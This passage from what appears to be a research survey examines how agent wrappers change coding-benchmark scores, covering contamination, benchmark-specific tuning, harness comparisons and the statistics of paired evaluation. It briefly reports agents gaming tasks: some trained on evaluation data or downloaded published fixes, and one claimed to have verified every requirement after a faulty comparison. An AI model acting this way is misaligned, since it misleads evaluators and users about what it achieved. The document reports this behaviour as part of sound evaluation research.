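[g + l − (g − l)²] / n.

With g at 0.12 and l at 0.02, the gain is ten points. If each set has 164 problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such gains is about eight points. Narrowing it to three points would take roughly 1,100 problems in each set. So even a carefully matched new set the size of HumanEval would detect only a large difference between the gains.

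The results from Wu and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison, because six of the ten leading submissions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in different wrappers. Subtracting the unflagged problems from the totals gives separate scores for the flagged and unflagged parts of the benchmark.

| Wrapper | Flagged problems (326) | Unflagged problems (174) | Lead over OpenHands, flagged | Lead over OpenHands, unflagged |
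|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM | 80.4% | 70.1% | 5.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Lingxi | 77.6% | 69.0% | 2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Refact | 77.3% | 69.0% | 2.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Tools | 76.1% | 65.5% | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Moatless | 74.2% | 64.4% | −0.6 points | 2.3 points |
| OpenHands | 74.8% | 62.1% | | |

The better wrappers have larger leads on the unflagged problems than on the flagged ones. Their leads should be smaller there if they came from bringing out remembered fixes. The difference is partly due to using OpenHands as the reference, since it did worst on the unflagged problems. EPAM's lead over Tools is nearly the same on both sets, at 4.3 points on the flagged problems and 4.6 on the unflagged ones.

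This is mild evidence that contamination did not create the differences between these wrappers. It is weaker evidence about the gain over a single call, because all six wrappers are full agents. The unflagged problems are also harder, and most of them are old, so a model may have seen their fixes in an earlier version of the code.

Kadam's results on HumanEval+ and on later contests offer little to compare, because there was no clear gain on either set.

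Reflexion is the best-known wrapper with results on both kinds of problem. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 40 hard LeetCode problems released after 8 October 2022, the date they give for the end of GPT-4's pretraining. It raised the number of problems GPT-4 solved from three to six. OpenAI had found almost the same baseline, with GPT-4 solving 3 of 45 hard LeetCode problems.

A gain on problems this new is hard to attribute to memorization, but it could be due to chance. If only three problems changed outcome, and each was equally likely to change either way, all three would change in the same direction one time in four. The wrapper also removed only 3 of the 37 failures, compared with more than half on HumanEval. Contamination could explain this difference, but so could the difficulty of the problems, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

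### Wrappers tuned to the benchmark

A wrapper can overfit to HumanEval even if the model was never trained on it. If the wrapper's designers choose the prompts, number of rounds and temperature by looking at scores on the 164 problems, the final score will be too high. *AI Agents That Matter* considers this a much more serious problem than contaminated training data, because designers can build what they know about the test directly into the system. In the extreme case, a wrapper could store all 164 solutions and score 100% with any model.

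Ordinary tuning also inflates scores, though by less. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a prompt that are all equally good. The spread of the Princeton group's five runs of GPT-4 without a wrapper suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs. With that much noise, the best of the 20 versions will score about 2.5 points above their true average. Re-running that version on the same problems would remove this gain, which may be one reason why several published scores were higher than all of their re-runs. But if a prompt happens to suit these particular problems, only testing it on new ones would remove that advantage.

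A clearer case comes from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent in mid-2024, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline from WebArena's developers. Its designers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which stops working if the site changes its addresses. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that this made sense for STeP's own goal of carrying out known tasks, but that its score would mislead someone choosing an agent for the web at large.

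Which problems to hold back depends on how general the claim is. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of generality and counts how many of 17 agent benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or plans for one. The examples in the third column apply these levels to a wrapper tuned on HumanEval.

| Claim | What to hold out | Example for a HumanEval wrapper | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
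|---|---|---|---|
| It works on problems of exactly this kind | New problems of the same kind | Unseen Python functions in HumanEval's format | 1 of 1 |
| It works on this task when conditions change | Problems that differ from those used in tuning | Functions with vaguer descriptions or no examples | 3 of 6 |
| It works across a whole field | Entire tasks | Fixing bugs or translating programs | 1 of 8 |
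| It works in general | Entire fields | Web tasks or question answering | 0 of 2 |

By this standard, results from a wrapper tuned and tested on the same 164 problems don't support even the first claim. Reflexion's MBPP results come closer to testing the second claim, and its Python score fell on that benchmark.

Problems that a wrapper's designers haven't used may still be in the model's training data. For example, MBPP can be used to check whether a wrapper was tuned too closely to HumanEval, even though MBPP is in many models' training data. New problems protect against contamination, but they stop being a fair test of the wrapper once its designers have tuned its prompts to them.

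## Changing the wrapper around current coding agents

Fixing a bug in a large project usually takes dozens of model calls, unlike solving a HumanEval problem. The model has to find the right files, edit them and run tests, and it needs software to carry out its commands and record the results. Recent experiments on coding agents therefore rarely include an unwrapped baseline, and instead compare different wrappers around the same model.

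Most of them use either SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs whose public fixes may be in training data, or Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks such as compiling software or setting up and debugging a system. Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench (2.0, 2.1, 4 and a separate Pro edition) are not comparable.

### Swaps and reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three wrappers of very different sizes. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions. Claude Code adds tools for reading and editing files, summarises the conversation when it grows too long, and sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call. OpenCode, an open-source product with similar features, sends about 7,000.

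They ran seven models in all three wrappers, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. These are the numbers of tasks solved among the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, with reruns after the comma:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
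| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No wrapper led in every comparison. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 percentage points. In the second run, each of the three wrappers solved 24 tasks.

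Totals like these hide some of the variation, because gains and losses cancel out. If two runs each solve 20 tasks, but each solves three that the other doesn't, six outcomes have changed. Liu and Han call the share of changed outcomes the flip rate. On the hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of wrapper and 26% for a change of model.

With 45 tasks, a flip rate of 13% means about six changed outcomes. If all six favoured the same wrapper, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If only five outcomes changed, all favouring the same wrapper, the probability would be about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. So a comparison on 45 tasks can detect only a very large difference, and finding no difference is weak evidence that the wrappers are equal.

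Liu and Han's results for four models on the other 447 tasks are more informative. A set of that size has an 80% chance of revealing a difference of about five points. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two wrappers, the data ruled out a difference larger than that. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the heaviest and lightest of the three wrappers, differed by 0.2 points on average. A single run could still mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The second difference was statistically significant, but the average difference across both runs was not.

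How many reruns an experiment needs depends on how much identical runs vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this variation on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran three agents with two models, 52 times per combination, and scored each final program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the average scores of the six combinations.

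For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two agents whose runs have standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

runs. A difference of 0.005 would take about 72 runs of each agent. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs fewer, since averaging over tasks removes some of the noise, but halving the difference still quadruples the number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified by Bjarnason and colleagues in which a two-point gain took about nine runs to detect and a one-point gain about 36.

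### Similar scores at different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that wrappers differed more in tokens used per solved task than in score. It tested two models once each on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, in three open-source wrappers. The last two columns show the total tokens used, including those used on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Wrapper | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
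|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The 40-fold gap in token use between Goose and OpenCode is probably overstated. With Qwen, Goose's figure comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far with every call, so 750 is implausibly low unless Goose's counter leaves out the repeated text. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* lists differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted all the tokens that passed through the providers' interfaces, on 300 workplace tasks with up to ten models, and found that OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many as Goose.

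*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also quotes a result from the paper on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one wrapper and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring wrapper used 65 times as many input tokens. A difference in how tokens were counted may account for part of that ratio too.

Liu and Han priced each run's tokens at the provider's rates. On the hardest tasks, the most expensive wrapper cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A small wrapper is not always cheap. If the instructions take P tokens and each step adds h tokens to the conversation, the total input over n steps is

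nP + h × n(n − 1) / 2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code averaged 104 steps and added about 1,300 tokens per step, which gives roughly 8.8 million input tokens, including its long instructions. mini-SWE-agent added about 1,000 tokens per step but took 141 steps, which gives 10.4 million.

New releases can also raise costs without raising scores. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code agent with one fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It found no significant improvement, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han compared a year-old release of Claude Code with the current one, using Claude Opus 5 in both. The old release solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks and the current one solved 35 or 36. The old release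 cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default.

### When the conversation no longer fits

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. On a long task, file contents and test logs can fill the window before the agent has changed any code. How the wrapper handles a full window can greatly affect the result.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two versions of one wrapper. In the plain version, the model sees the whole conversation, and the run ends when the conversation no longer fits. The modified version starts to shorten old tool results once the prompt reaches half the limit. It keeps the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones. It also tells the model to try something else when it keeps repeating a failing command, and it corrects a few predictable command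 mistakes. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the two versions solved these numbers of tasks:

| Context window, in tokens | Plain version | Modified version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +29 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +11 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −1 |

Each version ran only once on each task, but the gain at the smallest window is far too large to be random variation between runs. The modified version solved 34 tasks that the plain version failed, and failed five that the plain version solved. Three other models also improved at that window, by 9 to 31 tasks.

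The plain version had solved 59 fewer tasks because of the small window, and the modified version made up about half of that loss. The modified version also used about twice as many prompt tokens, because the plain runs stopped early. The experiment therefore can't show whether shortening the history works better than using the same number of tokens on a second attempt.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found the same pattern with four other models. They compared four ways of shortening or summarising the conversation with a wrapper that did nothing when the context window filled up. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the context raised scores by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000.

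As a rough model, the gain is the share of unmanaged runs that overflow times the share of those that context management rescues. At 32,000 tokens, 78.7% of the unmanaged runs overflowed, so a gain of 35.7 points implies that management rescued about 45% of them. At 128,000 tokens, only 8.7% overflowed, and the same calculation gives 31%. Most of the decline in the gain therefore comes from having fewer runs to rescue.

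Context management can also lower scores when the context window is large. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested it on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. Compressing the context lowered the scores of two strong models by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The agents also stopped much sooner, and Hu and colleagues suggest that compression had removed requirements and debugging details the models still needed.

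### When a model and a wrapper don't fit

Some wrappers do badly with one model and well with another. On the 447 easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two wrappers with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han traced much of this to a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code asks the model to continue when a response reaches its limit, but OpenCode doesn't. The limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed, and most had not changed any files. Excluding tasks where either run hit a limit or produced no score cut the deficit to between 3 and 5 points. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain that was not quite statistically significant.

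OpenCode's largest lead was 14 points over mini-SWE-agent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. The lead appeared in both runs, but luck probably accounts for some of it, because it was the largest of 21 differences on a set of 45 tasks. On the larger set, the two wrappers were less than two points apart.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger effects with two of the strongest public models. They used 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with a limit of eight hours per task:

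| Wrapper | Solved by Claude Opus 5 | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Code | 31 | Not tested |
| Codex | Not tested | 35 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task, but noise is unlikely to explain why Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI. At Liu and Han's flip rate, a rerun would change about eight outcomes, and some of those changes would cancel out. The claim that the two models swap ranks between wrappers is less certain, because Claude beat GPT by only five tasks in OpenHands.

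PI is a small wrapper with no default time limit on commands. If a command hangs and the model hasn't set a limit, the model receives no further output. Li and colleagues found 34 such runs across Terminal-Bench 4 and a second benchmark. GPT-6 Astra set time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it did so well there.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, it left out the command that closes the image editor, so the editor waited for more input. In PI, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and the model then worked out the problem and finished the task.

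A hung command is a spurious failure by METR's classification, because a default time limit would fix it on almost any task. PI's low score for Claude is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude can program.

A model may also call tools that a wrapper doesn't have. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In Goose, it kept calling a file-reading tool that didn't exist, while other models read files through the command line. But it made these calls on only 33 of the 261 tasks the researchers inspected, so the calls can't explain the whole gap. On other tasks, the model identified what to do but never wrote a plan and carried it out.

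### Whether gains shrink as models improve

If wrappers mainly make up for weak skills, stronger models should need them less. Results that Hu and colleagues collected from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard fit this. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

Part of that decline came from the higher baseline, which left fewer failures to fix. But OpenHands also removed a smaller share of failures with the newer model, 16% compared with 29% with the older one. Another wrapper, Tools, removed about 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so its lead shrank almost entirely because the baseline rose.

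Hu and colleagues also ran ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. If the two wrappers disagreed on 13% of the tasks, each of these leads would have a margin of error of about four points, so the decline could be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's lead was small with the weakest, larger with the middle ones, and 0.6 points with the strongest.

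On ProgramBench, stronger models gained more, and only the newest models did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. Extra tools can help more when the task is to build a whole program, but a weak model may not use them well enough to benefit.

Hu and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning turned off, which may have made the larger wrappers look more useful. Liu and Han compared Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with reasoning on and off on their hardest tasks. Turning reasoning off lowered the model's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but didn't lower it in Claude Code or OpenCode. The result is suggestive at best, with only two runs per setting on 45 tasks, but it fits the idea that a wrapper's structure and a model's own reasoning can partly replace each other.

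Fan and colleagues varied one component at a time. A tool for keeping a written plan raised the score of the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, by 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. For the two strongest models, it cut costs by about 30% and slightly lowered the scores. Replacing the file tools with a plain command line raised the largest Nemotron model's score by 3.6 points. The same change lowered the score of Mistral Medium 3.5, a model with a similar score, by 23.2 points, so overall strength doesn't determine which tools a model needs.

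Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between wrappers, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models. But the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and by 13.5 for GLM-5.3. Some variation would appear by chance even if all seven wrappers were equally good. If 13% of tasks changed result between two identical runs, the best and worst of seven such runs on 274 tasks would differ by about four points on average. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gaps.

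To check whether these preferences held on new tasks, Yao and colleagues chose the best wrapper for each model on one set of tasks and tested that choice on another. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points over using one wrapper for every model. The gain is real but much smaller than you would expect from the largest gaps.

Help with planning and tool use therefore seems to matter less as models improve, at least on short repairs. But the large differences between wrappers for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4 show that even a very capable model can fail many tasks in a wrapper that doesn't suit it.

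### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things, and only Liu and Han repeated whole runs to measure noise. The last column gives the largest difference in score for any one model.

| Source | Tasks | What changed | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 50, Terminal-Bench Pro | Whole wrapper | 8 points |
| Liu and Han | 45 or 447, SWE-bench Verified | Whole wrapper | 14 points on the small set, 9 on the large one |
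| Hu and colleagues | 200, ProgramBench | Whole wrapper | 9 points |
| Li and colleagues | 63, Terminal-Bench 4 | Whole wrapper | 27 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 274 workplace tasks | Whole wrapper | 39 points for one model, 5 to 10 for the other nine |
| Lewis | 169, SWE-bench Verified | Context handling and responses to repeated errors | 18 points with a small window, 1 with a large one |
| Fan and colleagues | 500, SWE-bench Verified | Context handling | 54 points with a small window, 8 with a large one |

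Replacing a whole wrapper often has less effect than changing how it handles old text. Finished products tend to share the basics: they run commands, return the output and usually do something sensible when the context window fills. Lewis and Fan and colleagues, by contrast, compared a wrapper that had one of these basics with one that lacked it, under conditions that made it essential. In an earlier test, Lewis ran the plain version and mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks with GPT-5.5. The two had the same outcome on 87.6% of tasks, which is close to the agreement Liu and Han found between reruns.

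Training may also tie a model to a particular wrapper. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one wrapper's records lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less between wrappers. Li and colleagues cite a training experiment called Polar, in which the same model gained 22.6 points when it trained in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, its developer's own agent. The model was probably already adapted to Qwen Code, so training there could add little.

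The evidence of such a tie is mixed for the leading commercial models. Claude Code was the best wrapper for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code on the hardest tasks and about two points better on the rest. This makes it less likely that tuning alone explains why Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench Hard after the switch to Claude Code.

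### What carries over to HumanEval

Extra attempts help on long tasks too. In the flight-delay experiment, the best of three attempts that followed the rules, chosen using data the agents could see, typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. Switching to a larger model added 0.0091.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation data, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Picking the highest score without reading the code would favour such runs, much as retrying against weak tests favours wrong programs.

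Models are still bad at checking their own work. Li and colleagues examined 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model ended with a report that it had verified every requirement. One task was to build a simulated game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. The model reached zero errors by comparing frame 60 of its own reference model with frame 40 of the console's output. When openJiuwen prompted it to check again, it repeated the faulty comparison. Similarly, model-written tests on HumanEval miss a mistake when the tests and the program share it.

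The outside-information test matters even more when an agent can use the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored runs that downloaded the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access. Otherwise, a wrapper with a better web tool could have scored higher without making the model better at coding.

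The size of a wrapper's gain on HumanEval doesn't predict the size of its gain in a current coding agent, or vice versa. HumanEval programs are too short to fill a modern context window, and solving them doesn't require searching a project or waiting for a long build. A wrapper that handles these problems well may therefore add nothing on HumanEval, and good HumanEval results don't show that a wrapper can handle them at all.

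None of these experiments repeats the Princeton group's comparison with a simple retry loop on the same budget. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one Claude Code run on the hardest tasks cost as much as three OpenCode runs. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, so three OpenCode attempts might well have solved more tasks than one Claude Code attempt. A user would still need a reliable way to tell which of the three had worked.

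## How to compare a wrapped model with its baseline

A hypothetical wrapper called LoopFix runs a model's program on the visible tests and, if it fails, has the model write a diagnosis before trying again. The model solves 131 of the 164 HumanEval problems (79.9%) with one plain call per problem and 150 (91.5%) with LoopFix. Whether this 11.6-point gain is impressive depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

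The purpose of an evaluation should shape every later decision, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide requires evaluators to score every system in the same way. Prompts and settings should stay constant in a test of a particular prompt, but they can differ between models when the goal is to find each model's best performance.

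### Choosing the baseline

| Question | Compare the wrapped model with | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Does this technique work? | The same model in a loop without the technique | Information, budget and tuning effort |
| What can this model do at its best? | The best score from other serious attempts with the same model | Information and scoring |
| Which system should I buy? | Every affordable alternative, including one call to a better model | The buyer's own tasks |
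| Does a weaker model now match a stronger one? | The stronger model in the same wrapper | Everything except the model |

A model's single-call average can be a misleading measure of its best performance. Wang (2025) gives an example with two models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each call. Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B's average is five times as high, but with a reliable checker and enough tries, A reaches 100% while B stays at 50%. HumanEval's visible tests are not that reliable, so a real wrapper would fall short of 100%.

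A buyer should measure cost with the system running as it will in actual use. *NovelQA*, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives the model all the questions about a book at once. *AI Agents That Matter* compared giving the model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much when the questions were asked together, but less than a twentieth as much when they were asked one at a time, as real readers would ask them.

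Testing whether a weaker model matches a stronger one requires giving both the wrapper. In the Princeton re-runs, GPT-3.5 trailed GPT-4 by 15.7 points without a wrapper and by 13.1 points when both used LDB. The gap between wrapped GPT-3.5 and unwrapped GPT-4 was only 9.4 points, which understates the difference for anyone who can use LDB with both models. Although GPT-4 gained fewer points from LDB than GPT-3.5 did, it arguably benefited more, because LDB removed 36% of GPT-4's failures and 24% of GPT-3.5's.

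*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at least two models in each of at least two wrappers to separate the effects of model and wrapper. The paper tested three models in three wrappers on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the wrapper moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one wrapper moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The variance between wrappers was 7.8 times the variance between models.

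That ratio calls for some caution because Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores, and their simplest wrapper could not retry a failed command or shorten a long conversation. The variance between models was 2.4 squared points. Chance alone would produce about 2.2 with three equally good models if identical runs disagreed on 13% of tasks, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. The grid is a sound design, but this result shows little about how much models differ in general.

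### A ladder of controls

Most wrappers change several things at once. A ladder of controls adds them one at a time, so that each score differs from the one before it in a known way. These are imaginary results for LoopFix:

| Control | What the model gets | Solved | What the increase isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | The problem and a minimal instruction | 131 | |
| Well-prompted call | A carefully tuned prompt that lists the visible tests | 138 | Better instructions |
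| Resampling | New tries, on LoopFix's budget, until a program passes the visible tests | 144 | More attempts and a way to choose between them |
| Resampling with feedback | The same, with the last failed program and its test results in each new prompt | 147 | Reading the failure |
| Full wrapper | The same, with a written diagnosis before each new program | 150 | The diagnosis |

Of the 19 extra problems, 13 came from the prompt and the retries. Comparing LoopFix only with the plain call would make all 19 look like gains from the wrapper. The Princeton group's warming baseline is an existing version of the resampling control.

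A step can also lower the score, as it did when Verma's small models were given their failed programs. A placebo prompt like Verma's can then show whether the old code or the test results caused the drop. How much each step changes the score depends on the order of the steps, since a better prompt may add less once the model has several tries.

All five controls need the same model version, problems, information and scoring. The same company should also run the model for every control, because the International Network warns that providers may serve one model with different context lengths or numerical precision. For the three HumanEval problems without visible tests, researchers should either write tests for every control to use or drop the problems from all of them. If LoopFix also asked the model to write tests, resampling would need access to tests made in the same way. Hidden tests should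 run only once, on the final program.

A ladder with five controls has ten possible comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. Researchers should choose the main comparison before they run anything. For LoopFix, the main comparison is between the full wrapper, which solved 150 problems, and resampling, which solved 144.

### What 164 problems can show

A system that solves 90% of HumanEval has a standard error of

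√(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) = 0.023,

or 2.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 4.6 points, either way, so it runs from 85.4% to 94.6%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. The interval is an estimate of the system's score on that larger set.

This formula becomes unreliable when scores approach 100%. For a system that solves 161 problems, it gives an interval from 96.1% to 100.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for percentages. The Wilson interval for 161 problems runs from 94.8% to 99.4%. At 90% the choice matters less,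 since the Wilson interval is 84.5% to 93.7%.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether LoopFix beats resampling. Both systems attempted the same problems, and they mostly find the same ones hard, so a paired comparison is more precise:

| | Resampling solves it | Resampling fails |
|---|---|---|
| LoopFix solves it | 141 | 9 |
| LoopFix fails | 3 | 11 |

The 152 problems on which the two systems agree can't favour either. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 12 problems would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 is

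2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.146.

LoopFix solved 9 problems that the baseline missed, and the baseline solved 3 that LoopFix missed. The exact McNemar test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence that LoopFix is better. If LoopFix had solved six extra problems and lost none, its lead would still be six, but the p-value would be 0.03. A report should therefore give both counts.

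The gain is 3.7 points. Its standard error is 2.1 points with pairing and would be 3.4 without it. A simple paired 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 7.8 points, though the exact test is slightly more conservative with so few disagreements. Miller also explains how to calculate the smallest gain that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For LoopFix, that is 5.9 points, or about ten problems. Detecting a gain of three points would take about 630 problems, nearly four times as many as HumanEval has.

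A high p-value doesn't show that two systems are equal. To support a claim that a weaker model matches a stronger one, researchers can choose a margin in advance and check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. Liu and Han used margins of two, three and five points. If two systems had identical HumanEval scores and disagreed on 12 problems, the interval would extend 3.5 points on either side of zero, which would rule out a difference of more than five points but not one of three.

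### Variation between problems and between runs

LoopFix's three extra losses could be problems it handles badly, or it might solve them on another run. One run can't separate these cases. Following Miller, the standard error of a gain after K runs of each system on n problems is

√{[ω² + (σ²_W + σ²_B) / K] / n}.

Here ω² measures how much the true gain varies from problem to problem, and σ²_W and σ²_B measure how much the results of the wrapper and the baseline vary between runs. More runs shrink only the part that comes from σ²_W and σ²_B.

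Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the LoopFix comparison comes from differences between runs. Five runs of each system would reduce the standard error from 2.1 to 1.4 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 1.2. If the average gain stayed at 3.7 points, five runs would make it statistically significant.

That share is a guess, but when Wang measured both kinds of variation across many benchmarks and model pairs, variation between runs was usually larger. On HumanEval, with two models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8, and averaging over many runs further reduces it to between 2 and 4.

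With several runs, researchers should average the results for each problem, then calculate the standard error across the 164 averages. Treating five runs as 820 separate problems would make the standard error far too small. The spread of the five total scores measures only variation between runs. That is enough for a claim about these exact 164 problems, but most claims about programming also cover other problems.

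Lowering the temperature is not a good way to reduce this noise. Miller warns that it may only turn variation between runs into variation between questions. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely answer, so it gets the first question right every time and the second wrong every time. The runs now agree, but scores vary more from question to question, and additional runs can't reduce that variation. Wang saw a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reading code. Variation between runs was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

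A few runs may not be enough to rank two agents on a single task. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time when comparisons were based on three runs. Liu and Han recommend reporting an unchanged rerun beside every difference between wrappers. This requires one extra run and shows readers roughly how much of the difference could be noise.

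NIST, the US standards agency, describes a more elaborate method in its report AI 800-3. The method fits a statistical model to the answers to individual questions to estimate how hard each question is and how accurate the AI model would be on questions outside the benchmark. In tests with 22 language models, it often measured uncertainty more precisely. It is probably unnecessary for comparing one wrapper with one baseline.

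### Equal budgets or each method at its best

An equal budget is the natural choice for testing a technique, since extra attempts alone can raise a score. The objection is that any single budget favours some methods over others. In the LDB experiments, resampling stopped improving after two or three rounds, so a larger budget would not help it further. *WybeCoder*'s team of agents took hundreds of calls to show an advantage over a single line of work, so a small budget would miss that advantage.

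Plotting each method's score at several budgets addresses most of this objection. Researchers who can test only one budget should choose an amount that a real user might pay. Running each method without a budget limit makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but it can't show that the technique caused a gain.

The baseline and the wrapped model should have the same limit on calls and the same rule for stopping. LoopFix may be allowed ten calls per problem but average only two, because most first programs pass. Giving the baseline exactly two tries on every problem would waste tries on the easy ones and leave too few for the hard ones.

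### Tokens or money

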